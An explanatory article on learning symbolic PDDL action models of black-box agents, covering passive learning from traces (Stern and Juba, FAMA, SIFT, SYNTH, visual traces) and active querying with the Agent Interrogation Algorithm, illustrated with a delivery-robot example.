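# Learning symbolic models of black-box agents by questioning and observing them

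## What does it mean to model a black-box agent in symbols?

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program takes a description of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Haslum, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to the Planning Domain Definition Language*, call planning model-based because it relies on such a description. An engineer normally writes the description of the actions. One line of research instead starts with an agent that can already act and tries to recover the description of its actions from outside.

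A user can give a black-box agent instructions and watch what it does, but cannot read its code, its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) or the weights of its neural network. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) presented what they believed to be the first method for learning a readable model of such an agent by choosing questions to ask it. The program that chooses the questions and builds the model is called the interrogator here and the agent-assessment module in the original papers.

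Verma, in *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, gives the example of a logistics company that has just bought delivery robots. The manager does not know whether the robots understand a task correctly or can carry it out safely. The manager could ask a human courier whether it would be all right to bring refrigerated food in an ordinary bag, and would be worried if the courier said yes. A robot may be unable to answer such a question, but it can attempt a task in a simulator while a program records what happens.

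A manager with a readable model of the robot could predict which jobs the robot can do and what has to be in place beforehand. The model would also show side effects, which are easy to miss when one checks only whether the job got done. Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, modelled an agent built on the language model GPT-4.1-mini in a small grid world of doors, keys and lava. In one entry of the learned model, the instruction to go to the north-west quarter succeeds 10% of the time, and as a side effect the agent needlessly picks up a key and opens a door. A written-out model also makes explanation possible. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, point out that some methods for explaining an agent's plans require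 one. A neural network trained to predict the robot's next state might serve for prediction, but it would be a poor basis for finding side effects or explaining the robot's plans, because the user could not read the network either.

### One action, written down

Suppose the robot accepts the instruction load_truck, which takes a package, a truck and a location. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava use this action as an example, and in the standard notation it looks like this:

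```
(:action load_truck
   :parameters   (?p ?t ?l)
   :precondition (and (at ?t ?l) (at ?p ?l))
   :effect       (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?l))))
```

A question mark indicates a variable, so ?p stands for any package, ?t for any truck, and ?l for any location. The preconditions list what must be true before the action can run, here that the truck and the package are at the same location. The effects list what the action changes, here that the package is now in the truck and no longer at the location. An action model is a set of such entries, one for each action.

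Suppose truck t1 and package p1 are both at location l1. The robot runs load_truck(p1, t1, l1), and in the new state p1 is in t1. If the robot is told to run the same action again, it fails because the precondition that p1 is at l1 is now false. The truck is still at l1, although the action's entry does not specify that it stays there.

That last convention is older than the notation. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. Each operator had a name with parameters, a precondition, and effects given as an "add list" of facts that become true and a "delete list" of facts that may no longer hold. An earlier system by Green needed a separate axiom for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes listed only the relations an action affects and assumed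 the rest persist. This keeps the entries short, but it also means that leaving a fact out of the effects implies the action doesn't change it, and a learned model can be wrong about that.

STRIPS is now mainly the name of the format, which is usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The committee of a 1998 planning competition designed PDDL so that different planners could work on the same problems. The manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), describes the language as a way to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which predicates and actions exist and what the actions do, with no advice about which action to choose. PDDL replaces the delete list with "not", as in the last line of the entry above. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) calls PDDL the de facto standard for non-hierarchical planning problems. According to the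 guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, STRIPS is the most basic subset of the language, and larger subsets add features such as conditional effects and preconditions containing "or".

The entry for load_truck is lifted, meaning its rule applies to any package, truck and location. Replacing the variables with p1, t1 and l1 gives a grounded action, which covers only those three objects. A lifted model is more useful because it still applies when the company buys another truck.

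### Where the symbols come from

Statements such as at(p1, l1) are instances of predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about objects that a program can check in any state. The user supplies the predicates, and they form the model's vocabulary. The robot does not work in these terms, and its simulator may store only coordinates, joint angles or pixels.

Each predicate comes with a test that runs on the raw state. For a simulator of stacked blocks, *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) defines on(a, b) as true when a and b have the same x and y coordinates and a has the greater z. An abstraction function applies all the tests to all the objects and returns the list of true statements. The interrogator then works only with that list.

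Describing a state in predicates can lose or distort information. The test for on(a, b) is slightly wrong, since it also counts the top block in a tower of three as being on the bottom one, and the paper uses it to show that vocabularies can be inaccurate. They can also be coarse. In their grid world, Bramblett and colleagues recorded only which quarter of the grid the agent and the key were in, which made many different positions the same abstract state. A vocabulary can also lack a predicate it needs. If the manager supplies no predicate for refrigeration, no amount of questioning will produce a model that settles the matter of the ordinary bag. Most of this research takes the vocabulary as given and leaves finding good predicates to other work. That division of labour is reasonable, but it makes the model depend heavily on whoever writes the predicates.

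### What the interrogator has to work with

In the original set-up, the interrogator receives three inputs. The agent supplies its instruction set, which lists the name and parameters of each action (load_truck, for example, has three parameters). The user supplies the vocabulary, with a test for each predicate. The third input is a simulator in which the agent can run. Bramblett and colleagues require their simulator to reset to a starting state, return to any state it has already visited, advance one step when given an action, and list the possible actions.

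The interrogator has no access to the agent's code, policy or weights, and it has to find the preconditions and effects of the agent's actions itself. The agent doesn't need to represent the user's vocabulary, the language of the model, or even its own preconditions. An agent that has never represented the rule "the package must be here" can still try to load an absent package and fail, and the interrogator only needs to observe that failure.

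Verma and colleagues argue in the 2021 paper that it is reasonable to require a simulator. Developers of game-playing programs, autonomous cars and factory robots already test their systems in third-party simulators, and a company that opens a simulator to an assessor can keep its internal software private. The argument seems sound for those kinds of agents, but it is weaker for an agent that works in a live office or on the open web, where returning to an earlier state may be impossible. In the 2023 paper, Verma and colleagues add that an assessor can put the questions to an agent acting in the real world where safety is not at stake.

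The 2019 method also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, that the interrogator can see the whole abstract state, and that the agent's true behaviour fits a STRIPS-like model in the user's vocabulary. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Bramblett and colleagues, for example, allow outcomes to depend on chance and do not need a list of what the agent can do, because their program discovers this from the agent's behaviour.

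The interrogator collects a set of traces. A trace is the record of a run, and traces differ in how much they contain. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, distinguish action traces, which list only the actions, from state-action traces, which also give the full state before and after every action. Traces with partial observations of each state fall between the two. For the delivery robot, an action trace might be load_truck(p1, t1, l1), drive(t1, l1, l2), unload_truck(p1, t1, l2). The corresponding state-action trace would add where the truck and the package are at each step.

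### When is a model right?

The standard tests of correctness concern transitions, each of which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Verma and colleagues (2023) call a model sound if the agent can produce every transition the model allows, and complete if the model allows every transition the agent can produce.

A model can have one of these properties without the other, as load_truck shows. If we remove the precondition that the package is at the location, the model predicts that the robot can load a package from the other side of town. It is then unsound but still complete, because its predictions include every real loading. If we instead keep that precondition and add a false one, that the truck must be refrigerated, the model is sound, because everything it predicts can happen, but incomplete, because the robot can load any truck. A manager who relied on this model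 would wrongly believe that groceries could only be loaded into refrigerated trucks, so soundness alone offers little assurance. Some errors make a model both unsound and incomplete. If the model omits the effect that the package is no longer at the location, it predicts that a loaded package is both in the truck and on the dock, so it gets every successful loading wrong.

Bramblett and colleagues add a distinction between the transitions observed so far and all possible transitions. A model should be complete with respect to the observations, since it should at least account for what has already happened. Its soundness should be judged against all possible transitions, although these aren't fully known during learning. Requiring soundness with respect to the observations would forbid every prediction about untried states, and a model must make such predictions to generalise.

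Even asking every permitted question may leave more than one possible model. For example, we could add a precondition to load_truck that the package is not already in the truck. In ordinary operation, a package at a location is never in a truck, so the new precondition holds whenever the old ones do, and no run from an ordinary state can distinguish the two versions. Models that no permitted question can distinguish are functionally equivalent. Verma and colleagues prove that their 2019 method returns a set of models, each functionally equivalent to the agent's own. Which models count as equivalent depends on the questions allowed. If the simulator could start from an impossible state, with the package in both places at once, a question could distinguish the two versions of load_truck.

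### Why guessing fails

There are too many candidate models to skip the questions and test each model in turn. For one action and one proposition, such as "the package is at the location", the precondition can require the proposition to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. The effect can make the proposition true, make it false, or leave it out. This one pair therefore has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations.

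| | Effect: becomes true | Effect: becomes false | Effect: no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precondition: must be true** | redundant | package at location | truck at location |
| **Precondition: must be false** | possible | redundant | possible |
| **Precondition: does not matter** | package in truck | possible | possible |

Two of the nine cells are redundant because their effect matches their precondition. An action that requires a proposition to be true and then makes it true leaves that proposition unchanged, so the cell describes the same behaviour as "must be true, no change". The same applies to false. Without these two cells there are 7 distinct roles, and the table shows which of them the three propositions of load_truck occupy.

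In each action, every proposition can take any of its 7 roles, independently of the others. With 2 actions and 5 propositions there are 10 such choices, so there are 7<sup>10</sup> = 282,475,249 possible models. A program testing one model per second would need almost nine years to try them all. Real problems are far larger. The predicate at(?x, ?y) alone can be filled with the three parameters of load_truck in nine ways, including odd ones such as a truck being at itself. For Logistics, a standard planning benchmark about parcels and vehicles, Verma and colleagues count 18 propositions of this kind and 6 actions. That gives 7<sup>108</sup> models, a number with 92 digits. If outcomes have probabilities, the set of possible models is infinite.

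Asking the agent about each proposition in turn would not help either, since an agent that only acts in a simulator cannot report its actions' preconditions and effects. But a single run can eliminate many models at once. Suppose the robot carries out an action successfully, and the interrogator sees the full state before and after. If a proposition was true both times, only 3 of its 7 roles fit: required and unchanged, not required and unchanged, or not required and made true. If it was false both times, 3 roles also fit, and if it changed, only 2 do. One successful run of each of the two actions therefore cuts the 282 million models to at most 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049. The remaining models differ on questions those runs could not settle, such as whether the truck had to be at the dock or just happened to be there.

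## What can be learned by only watching the agent?

A program that only watches an agent can learn only from traces of what the agent happened to do. Researchers have learned action models from traces ranging from full state-action sequences to bare lists of actions and even pictures. One mistake that is easy to make with the richest traces also occurs with the others.

### When the traces show every state

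*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) studies agents that must not fail an action. Its example is a team of nano-robots delivering drugs inside a human body, where nobody can try an action just to see what happens. The learning program gets only records of successful runs, for instance from when a human operator controlled the agent.

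It cuts each trace into triples, each containing the state before an action, the action itself and the state after it. It then gathers all the triples for one action. If a statement was false in any state where the action ran, it cannot be a precondition, because the action ran without it. If it was true every time, it may be a precondition or it may have been true by accident. Anything that changed between the two states is an effect, and anything that was false in some state after the action cannot be one. Let s be the state before and s′ the state after, each written as a set of literals (a literal is a statement or its negation), and let s′ \ s be the literals in s′ that are not in s. Then:

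```
pre(a)  ⊆  intersection of all s
union of all (s′ \ s)  ⊆  eff(a)  ⊆  intersection of all s′
```

These rules allow a range of models, and Stern and Juba pick the most cautious one. It includes every possible precondition, but its only effects are the changes the program has observed. They prove that this model is sound (they call it "safe"), meaning that every action it allows can be run and will have the result it predicts.

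The model can leave out a real effect and still predict every result correctly. Suppose that loading a package always switches on the truck's hazard lights, but the lights were already on in every recorded loading. The recordings show no change, so the program leaves the lights out of the effects. It also lists "lights on" as a precondition, because they were on every time. The model therefore makes predictions only for loadings that start with the lights on, and those loadings don't change the lights.

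Stern and Juba illustrate the method with one truck, one package and three places, A, B and C. In the first trace the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it. Each drive appears only once, with the package in one particular place, so the learned model requires the package to be there for that drive. A second trace removes these requirements.

No fixed number of traces guarantees the exact model. An action may never appear, or it may appear in too few kinds of state to tell its preconditions apart. Stern and Juba therefore ask how many traces make the model useful. They assume that the traces and the future tasks come from the same probability distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, a planner using the cautious model will then solve a new task with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the number of traces m satisfies

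```
m  ≥  (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))
```

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables that describe a state, and d is the largest number of values a variable can take. The truck example has 12 actions (six drives, three pick-ups and three unloadings) and two variables, and the package's position can take four values. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3,629 traces. That is a lot for a world with only 12 states, because the bound has to cover the least helpful distribution possible. The bound's growth rate matters more than this figure. It grows linearly with the number of variables and only slightly faster than linearly with the number of actions, while the number of candidate models grows exponentially with both.

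### The full tank

In a made-up example, a delivery robot drives a truck and always fills the tank just before it loads anything. A program watches the robot and records four statements about each state in which load_truck ran.

| | Truck at location | Package at location | Truck empty | Tank full | Did loading work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trace 1** | true | true | true | true | yes |
| **Trace 2** | true | true | false | true | yes |
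| **Traces 3 to 1,000** | true | true | varies | true | yes |
| **Trial with half a tank** | true | true | true | false | yes |

After trace 1, all four statements are possible preconditions. In trace 2 the robot loads a second package, which rules out "truck empty". The other three statements are true in every later trace, so the elimination rule removes nothing more. Any subset of the three could be the real precondition, so eight possibilities remain even after a thousand traces. In the cautious model, a full tank remains a precondition for loading a package.

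Then someone drains half the tank and tells the robot to load. The loading works, so "tank full" cannot be a precondition, and four possibilities remain. This one trial rules out possibilities that 998 more traces could not. A failure would also have left four possibilities. The truck and the package were both in place, so the full tank would have been the only thing missing and would have to be a precondition, assuming that the real preconditions are among the recorded statements.

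The model with the false precondition is still safe, since a planner that uses it will refuel before every loading and its plans will work. But it is incomplete, like the model that required refrigerated trucks. The sample bound doesn't rule out this incompleteness, because it guarantees success only on tasks from the same distribution as the traces, where the tank is always full.

Stern and Juba learn only from successes. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) uses failures as well. For each action, its program VSLAM keeps track of all the preconditions and effects that fit the evidence so far by storing only the two ends of the range, a machine learning technique known as version spaces. The cautious end is Stern and Juba's model. The optimistic end is a model that requires only what the failures have shown to be necessary. A success can remove preconditions from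 the cautious end, and a failure can add them to the optimistic end. If several missing statements could explain a failure, the optimistic end splits into alternatives, one for each.

Aineto and Scala prove that the cautious end gives the best sound model the evidence allows, and the optimistic end the best complete one. The complete model may need alternative preconditions and several possible outcomes for the same action, which STRIPS cannot express. When the two ends coincide, the program can conclude that it has found the exact model. If no model fits, either the records contain errors or the agent does not follow a model of the assumed form. In the truck example, the two ends differ on loading with half a tank, so that is the case worth trying. Aineto and Scala speculate that a program which picks its own trials should look between the two ends.

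They tested both models on four planning benchmarks, taking successes from a planner's solutions and failures from actions tried at random. They scored each model on how well it classified new examples as possible or impossible. The optimistic model was generally better early on, but the cautious one overtook it as examples accumulated. The cautious model did best in domains such as Blocks, where the data contained 66 successes and 882 failures, because strict preconditions are closer to the truth there. Neither model was best in every domain, so an assessor with few records would do well to keep both.

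### When most of the states are missing

Elimination is easy when the trace records full states. It fails when the trace gives only the first and last states, because the learner can't tell what was true when each action ran. In *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning*, Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia (2019) get around this by turning the learning problem into a planning problem that an ordinary planner can solve. Their system FAMA builds on this reduction. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava used FAMA as the passive method to compare with their questioning program.

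The planner's goal is to reproduce every recorded example. It starts with a draft model in which each action has every possible precondition and no effects, and it can edit the draft by removing preconditions or adding effects. It then runs the edited actions from a recorded starting state, after which it can't make any more edits. If the result matches the recorded final state, it moves on to the next example. The edits at the start of any plan that passes all the checks define the learned model. In one of the paper's examples, the record consists of a tower of four blocks, the same tower upside down, and the eight actions in between. The method also works without the actions, but then the planner has to find those too.

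Aineto and colleagues show that the reduction does not rule out any possible STRIPS model. But the planning problem grows with the number of examples and the number of parameters that the actions and predicates take.

A model can fit a sparse record and still be wrong. Suppose a trace records that the package and the truck start at l1, that the robot loads, drives and unloads, and that both end up at l2. In one model that fits, loading puts the package in the truck and unloading takes it out. In another, loading makes the package vanish from l1 and unloading makes it appear at l2, and it is never in the truck. This second model would also let the robot unload packages from an empty truck. A trace that ended halfway, with the package on board, would rule it out. The full tank is a problem here too, because the draft starts with every precondition, and if the tank was full at every loading,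 nothing forces the planner to remove that one.

### When the traces show only actions

With even less information, the program sees only a list of actions, without states or predicates. It then has to invent the predicates and learn how the actions change them.

LOCM, a system by Cresswell, McCluskey and West, did this by following each object through the trace and noting which actions directly follow one another in its history. For example, after a package is loaded, the next action on it is an unloading, never another loading. In *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2024) credit LOCM with this idea and with speed, but point out that it is a heuristic and that nobody knows exactly when it works. They give a small domain in which one action has two separate preconditions. LOCM finds only one, because one is enough to explain why the action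 never runs twice in a row.

Another approach starts from a complete map of a small problem, with a dot for every state and a labelled arrow for every action. *Learning First-Order Representations for Planning from Black-Box States* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) searches for the simplest model that would produce the same map. This recovers the predicates too, but the basic version needs a map with no gaps or errors. Gösgens and colleagues say that such methods do not scale beyond a few hundred states.

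Their own program, SIFT, keeps LOCM's idea and adds a test that they can prove things about. It assumes that no action makes a statement true when it is already true, or false when it is already false. Every action that affects a statement must therefore flip it. Here is their main example, moved to the delivery truck:

```
load(p1, t1, l1), drive(t1, l1, l2), unload(p1, t1, l2), load(p1, t1, l2)
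```

Suppose SIFT guesses that only load and unload affect some fact about a package. The relevant actions for p1 are then load, unload, load. This sequence is consistent if load switches the fact on and unload switches it off, so SIFT keeps the guess. A person would recognise the fact as "the package is on a truck". Now suppose SIFT guesses that only load affects the fact. The relevant actions are then load, load, and the second would have to undo the first. This is impossible because load always has the same effect, so SIFT rejects the guess.

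SIFT runs this test on every possible guess. Each test is fast, but there can be many guesses. Gripper, a benchmark about a robot that carries balls between rooms, has 16,383 guesses about pairs of objects alone. SIFT cuts these to 12 by working out which objects are of the same type. The guesses that survive the test become the model's predicates.

SIFT then finds the preconditions by elimination again, keeping whatever was always true or always false when an action ran. A full tank can therefore reappear as a precondition, even though nobody gave SIFT a predicate for fuel. Suppose the traces include a refuel action, each drive uses up the fuel, and the robot always refuels just before loading. SIFT will invent a predicate that refuel makes true and drive makes false, and list it as a precondition of load.

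Gösgens and colleagues prove that some finite set of traces is always enough for SIFT to learn a model equivalent to the hidden one. The proof uses traces that also reveal when two states are the same. Checking whether a particular set of traces is enough is hard, and they note that the problem may be undecidable in general.

SIFT learned from five random traces in each of 14 domains, and the researchers checked the results on larger problems. The learned models passed every check in 12 domains, with traces of 25 to 800 actions. These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had set the trace lengths at roughly the minimum that would produce them. Scores drop with less data. In the Delivery domain, the success rate was 36% with one trace, 68% with two, 84% with three and 100% with four.

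The two failures were Sokoban (4%) and Grid (0%), where an agent acting at random soon gets stuck. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but cannot pull them. When the researchers added a pull action, the score rose to 100%. They made a similar change to Grid, letting the agent lock doors again. Without that change, no number of plain traces is enough, because each lock opens only once, from one side, and the traces don't show that opening it from another side would lead to the same state.

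SIFT's predicates also come without names. In the blocks domain, SIFT finds a relation that is true when two blocks touch, whichever one is on top, and a reader has to work out what it means. This is a drawback for a user who wants a model in familiar terms, but SIFT can find predicates that the user's vocabulary lacks.

### Shorter action names

SIFT needs detailed action descriptions. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a person would say "up", but a STRIPS trace has to include the tile, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters. Someone who can write such a trace already knows a good part of the model.

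*Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) allows the short form, but its program, SYNTH, also needs the states as input. It fills in the missing objects by learning descriptions that each fit exactly one object. For "up", the missing objects are the blank cell, the neighbouring cell in the relevant direction, and the tile in that cell. SYNTH must be able to identify the missing objects one at a time, each from the ones before it. Under this condition and SIFT's assumption that actions always change what they affect, a suitable finite set of traces provably yields an equivalent model. SYNTH passed all its checks in every test domain, although the traces contained only about half of the usual action arguments. One version of the tile puzzle needed a five-by-five board, because on smaller boards SYNTH learned descriptions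 that did not hold in general, the same kind of mistake as in the full-tank example.

The 2026 paper by Gösgens and colleagues combines the two programs. SIFT+ takes no states as input but can still handle shortened actions, such as a "drop" that omits the object dropped. It invents predicates that can be true of only one object at a time, like "the package the robot is holding", and uses them to fill in the missing object. SYNTH+ also uses observations of a few chosen predicates. For some of these, it needs only what is true near the agent, such as which cells are next to the agent's.

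Their proofs need two further conditions. The agent must be able to get back to its starting state from anywhere it can reach, and the hidden predicates and missing objects must not depend on each other in a circle. The first condition excludes agents that can do something irreversible, such as a robot that can break a package. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the programs also learned some domains that violate the first one. SIFT+ passed all its checks in every domain it was tested on, with 55% of the action arguments visible on average. Running times ranged from a few seconds for blocks to about 31 hours for Driverlog, a benchmark about drivers, trucks and packages.

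### Learning from pictures

Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, also omit from the traces which actions were taken. Each trace gives the first and last states in symbols and the states in between only as images. They give the program the predicates, the objects, and each action's name and parameters. It has to infer what each image shows, which action happened between one image and the next, and what the actions do.

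One neural network predicts the state from an image, and another predicts the action from two neighbouring states. A third component, ROSAME, represents the action model as a set of probabilities, such as the probability that a statement is a precondition of an action. The program trains all three together so that their outputs agree, but they can agree and still be wrong. In the blocks domain, picking a block up from the table looks much like taking it off another block, and once the program confuses the two, each component can reinforce the error in the others.

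Xi and colleagues therefore add a solver that strictly enforces the logic of planning. At regular intervals, it takes three or four traces and finds the closest fully consistent set of states, actions, preconditions and effects. The networks then train on this corrected version. The solver slows down as traces get longer, so the experiments used traces of only three to nine steps.

With 2,000 traces per domain, split between training and testing, the program recovered the true action model without error in all six set-ups. It correctly identified 97.8% to 100% of the statements in each state and 81.4% to 100% of the actions. The learned model can therefore be exactly right even when the program misidentifies almost a fifth of the actions, as it did in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Two of the six set-ups, Logistics and the 8-puzzle, did not need the solver.

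These results are impressive, but we can learn little from them about a case like the full tank. When a statement is true both before and after an action, the traces may not show whether it is a precondition, and ROSAME's training is designed to favour including it. That helps in the benchmarks, where real preconditions of this kind are common and easy to miss. For a robot that always refuels first, it would make the model more likely to wrongly include a full tank as a precondition.

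### What the agent can do and what it prefers to do

The full tank got into the model because the robot habitually went to the pump before loading. A trace records the effect of an action. For example, the robot ran load_truck in a certain state, and the package ended up in the truck. The effect would have been the same whoever chose the action, so Stern and Juba can accept traces from any planner or human expert. But a trace also records the agent's choices, such as going to the pump first. Those choices reflect the robot's preferences or programming and have no bearing on what loading requires.

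The elimination rule removes a precondition when an action succeeds without it, and keeps the precondition if no such case is observed. Whether such a case comes up depends on the agent's choices, so the rule's removals are much more trustworthy than the preconditions it keeps. The rule keeps many preconditions when the agent has regular habits.

Some evidence suggests that purposeful behaviour quickly stops being informative. Aineto and Scala took their successful examples from a planner's solutions to 20 problems per domain. In the original versions of the benchmarks, the number of distinct examples stopped growing after the second problem, and they had to add extra parameters to the actions to make the learning task harder. By contrast, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner tested SIFT on random behaviour, and Xi and colleagues also generated their traces by choosing actions at random. An agent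 that acts at random will eventually try to load with half a tank. The success rates in these two studies therefore probably overstate what the same methods would learn from watching a competent robot.

The opposite mistake is to read a preference into the model. An action model predicts what would happen if the robot carried ice cream in an ordinary bag, but not whether the robot would ever choose to do so. An action's absence from the traces is also ambiguous. If the robot never loads a package at night, it may be unable to, or it may never choose to. Telling it to load one at night, which in causal terms is an intervention rather than an observation, would show which is true, as long as the robot attempts whatever it is told to do.

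## How does an interrogator choose its questions?

A program that can give the robot instructions can drain half the tank and tell it to load, but it first has to choose that trial from all the others, most of which would show nothing new. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma et al.) automates this choice with the Agent Interrogation Algorithm. The algorithm takes two candidate models, looks for a task on which they predict different results, and has the agent attempt that task.

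Each question consists of a start state and a plan. The agent carries out the plan in the simulator as far as it can, and the answer is the number of steps it completed and the state it ended in. Unlike Stern and Juba's method, the interrogator doesn't need the states in between.

### One slot at a time

The algorithm divides a model into slots, one for each combination of predicate, action, and place (precondition or effect). In each slot, the predicate can be positive, negative, or absent.

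The load_truck example uses three predicates: the truck is at the location, the package is at the location, and the package is in the truck. That gives six slots and 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 ways to fill them, some of which describe the same behaviour. The algorithm starts with every slot empty and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an empty slot.
2. Make three copies of the current partial model, one for each value of the slot.
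3. For each pair of copies, find a question to which they predict different answers.
4. Put the question to the agent and discard any copy that its answer contradicts.
5. Carry on with the copies that are left, until no slot is empty.

Suppose the robot loads a package while the truck is at the location. The value "the truck must not be there" is then wrong, whatever the other five slots contain. Later steps only fill empty slots, so every full model built from this copy would contain the same mistake. This one answer therefore lets the algorithm discard the copy and, with it, 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 of the 729 full models. In general, a partial model with n empty slots stands for 3<sup>n</sup> full models, and the algorithm never has to write them out.

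When the agent completes a plan, a partial model passes the algorithm's comparison if it also allows the whole plan and everything in its predicted final state is true in the agent's final state. The agent's state may contain more than the model predicted, because a partial model makes no prediction about its empty slots.

### A planner finds the question

Two rival models of load_truck might both predict that the package ends up in the truck, but model 1 requires both the truck and the package to be at the location, while model 2 requires only the truck. To find a state and plan for which their predictions differ, the algorithm turns the search into a planning problem and gives it to an ordinary planner, instead of trying states and plans at random.

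The planning problem contains two copies of every predicate, so that the planner can keep track of what each model predicts. The copies are identical in the start state. The two versions of each action become one combined action:

```
load_truck(?p, ?t, ?l)
   can run if:  model 1 allows it, or model 2 allows it
   when both models allow it:
        apply model 1's effects to copy 1
        apply model 2's effects to copy 2
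   when only one model allows it:
        make "disagree" true

goal:  "disagree" is true, or
       some statement is true in one copy and false in the other
```

Any plan that reaches the goal is a distinguishing query. If the truck starts at l1 and the package is somewhere else, the plan needs only one step, load_truck(p1, t1, l1). Model 2 allows this step and model 1 does not, so "disagree" becomes true. To distinguish model 1 from the correct model, which adds that the package leaves the location, the truck and the package should both start at l1. After one loading, the copies differ on whether the package is still at l1.

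A plan can begin with steps that reach the state needed to tell the models apart. For example, if the truck starts at l1 and the test requires it to be elsewhere, the plan can first drive it to l2 and then tell the robot to load at l1. The competing models differ in one slot of one action, so that action always comes last, and the earlier steps only set up the test. The longest plans in the experiments had three steps. If the planner finds no plan from one start state, the algorithm tries another from a stored pool.

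The empty slots can make the algorithm discard the correct model, as Verma and Srivastava describe in an extended report from 2024, *Learning Causally Accurate Models for Autonomous Assessment of Deterministic Black-Box Agents*. Suppose the algorithm is testing whether the package must be in the truck before the robot can unload it. The package starts at the location, and the plan is to load it and then unload it. The correct rival predicts that unloading will fail, because the effects of loading are still empty slots and in this model the package never got into the truck. The wrong rival, which requires the package not to be in the truck, predicts success. The robot completes both steps, as the wrong rival predicted.

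To prevent this, the planning problem includes an extra "unknown" predicate for effects that are still empty. The two rival models then no longer predict different results for the load-and-unload plan, so the planner has to find another question, such as having the robot unload a package that starts in the truck.

An alternative to comparing models in pairs is to score each possible question by how much information it should bring. This is the usual method in active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program selects its own data. Verma and colleagues considered it infeasible because every possible plan would need a score. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a more recent program, OHCAM, that avoids this problem by sampling. OHCAM maintains probabilities over candidate models, simulates several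 steps ahead in models drawn from them, and picks the action that should reduce its uncertainty most. If an action might fail, its score gives less weight to what it could reveal about effects, since a failed action shows none. When OHCAM reaches its limit on actions, it returns the most probable model. This is practical when trials must be limited, whereas the Agent Interrogation Algorithm aims to settle every slot with certainty.

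### When the agent cannot run the plan

The algorithm discards a model only if the agent completes the plan. A failure is harder to interpret because it can have several causes.

In an example from Verma and colleagues, two partial models of loading require only that the truck be at the location. One predicts that loading puts the package in the truck, and the other that it changes nothing. Because neither model includes a condition on the package's location, the planner may choose a start state with the truck at l1 and no package there. Both models predict that the robot can load in this state, but it can't, so the question doesn't show which model is right about the effect.

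Verma and Srivastava show that keeping whichever models predict a failure can mean keeping a wrong model and rejecting a correct one. Suppose the package is in the truck, but the truck is not at the location where the robot is told to unload the package. The robot fails because the truck is in the wrong place. A model that wrongly requires the package not to be in the truck also predicts failure. A partial model that correctly requires the package to be in the truck predicts success, because its slot for the truck's location is still empty.

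The algorithm can't avoid such failures by choosing better questions. The hypotheses "the truck must be there" and "the truck's location does not matter" predict different results only when the truck is somewhere else. If the truck must be there, the agent fails every such test. A completed plan therefore can't show that a statement is a precondition, so the algorithm has to learn every precondition by working out why the agent failed.

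To do this, it searches its pool for a state in which the failed action works and everything that was true when the action failed is also true. In the example, this could be a state with both the truck and the package at l1. Stern and Juba's rule then eliminates everything that is false in that state as a possible precondition. Next, the algorithm changes the statements that differ between the two states, one at a time, and has the agent try the action again after each change. If a single change turns success into failure, the changed statement must be the cause. Here the only difference is that the package is at l1, so this must be a precondition, and the algorithm can fill the slot.

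Published descriptions of this step differ. *Learning Interpretable Models for Black-Box Agents* (Verma and Srivastava, 2020) describes an earlier version, which starts from a state in which the action should work and puts the suspected causes of the failure back one by one. *Learning Interpretable Action Models of Simulated Agents Through Agent Interrogation* (Marpally, 2021) says that for agents without a simulator, the program starts with every predicate true and then removes each one the action doesn't need. For the delivery robot, the starting state would have the package at every location and in every truck.

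An agent that is only a hidden list of rules can be started in such a state, but many simulators would reject the state. In Sokoban, the box-pushing game, a square can't be both clear and a wall, and the player has to be on some square. Marpally's program gives the same answer for an invalid start state as for an action that fails at the first step, so if removing a statement makes the state invalid, the interrogator could mistake that statement for a precondition.

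Marpally's remedy is to look for any valid state in which the action works without the statement, and to call the statement a precondition only if there is none. Searching all the states takes a lot of computation, but he warns that without such a search the final model may contain false preconditions. The full tank could also be mistaken for a precondition of loading. An interrogator can easily rule it out if it can set the fuel level in the simulator, but if the simulator always starts with a full tank, the interrogator has to find a plan that uses some fuel before the loading.

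### The whole of load_truck

Suppose the simulator accepts any start state. Four different runs are then enough to fill all six slots.

| Start state | Does loading work? | What the interrogator learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Truck and package at l1** | yes | Neither has to be absent, and the package need not be in the truck |
| **Package at l1, truck elsewhere** | no | The truck must be there |
| **Truck at l1, package elsewhere** | no | The package must be there |
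| **Truck and package at l1, package also in the truck** | yes | It does not matter whether the package is already in the truck |

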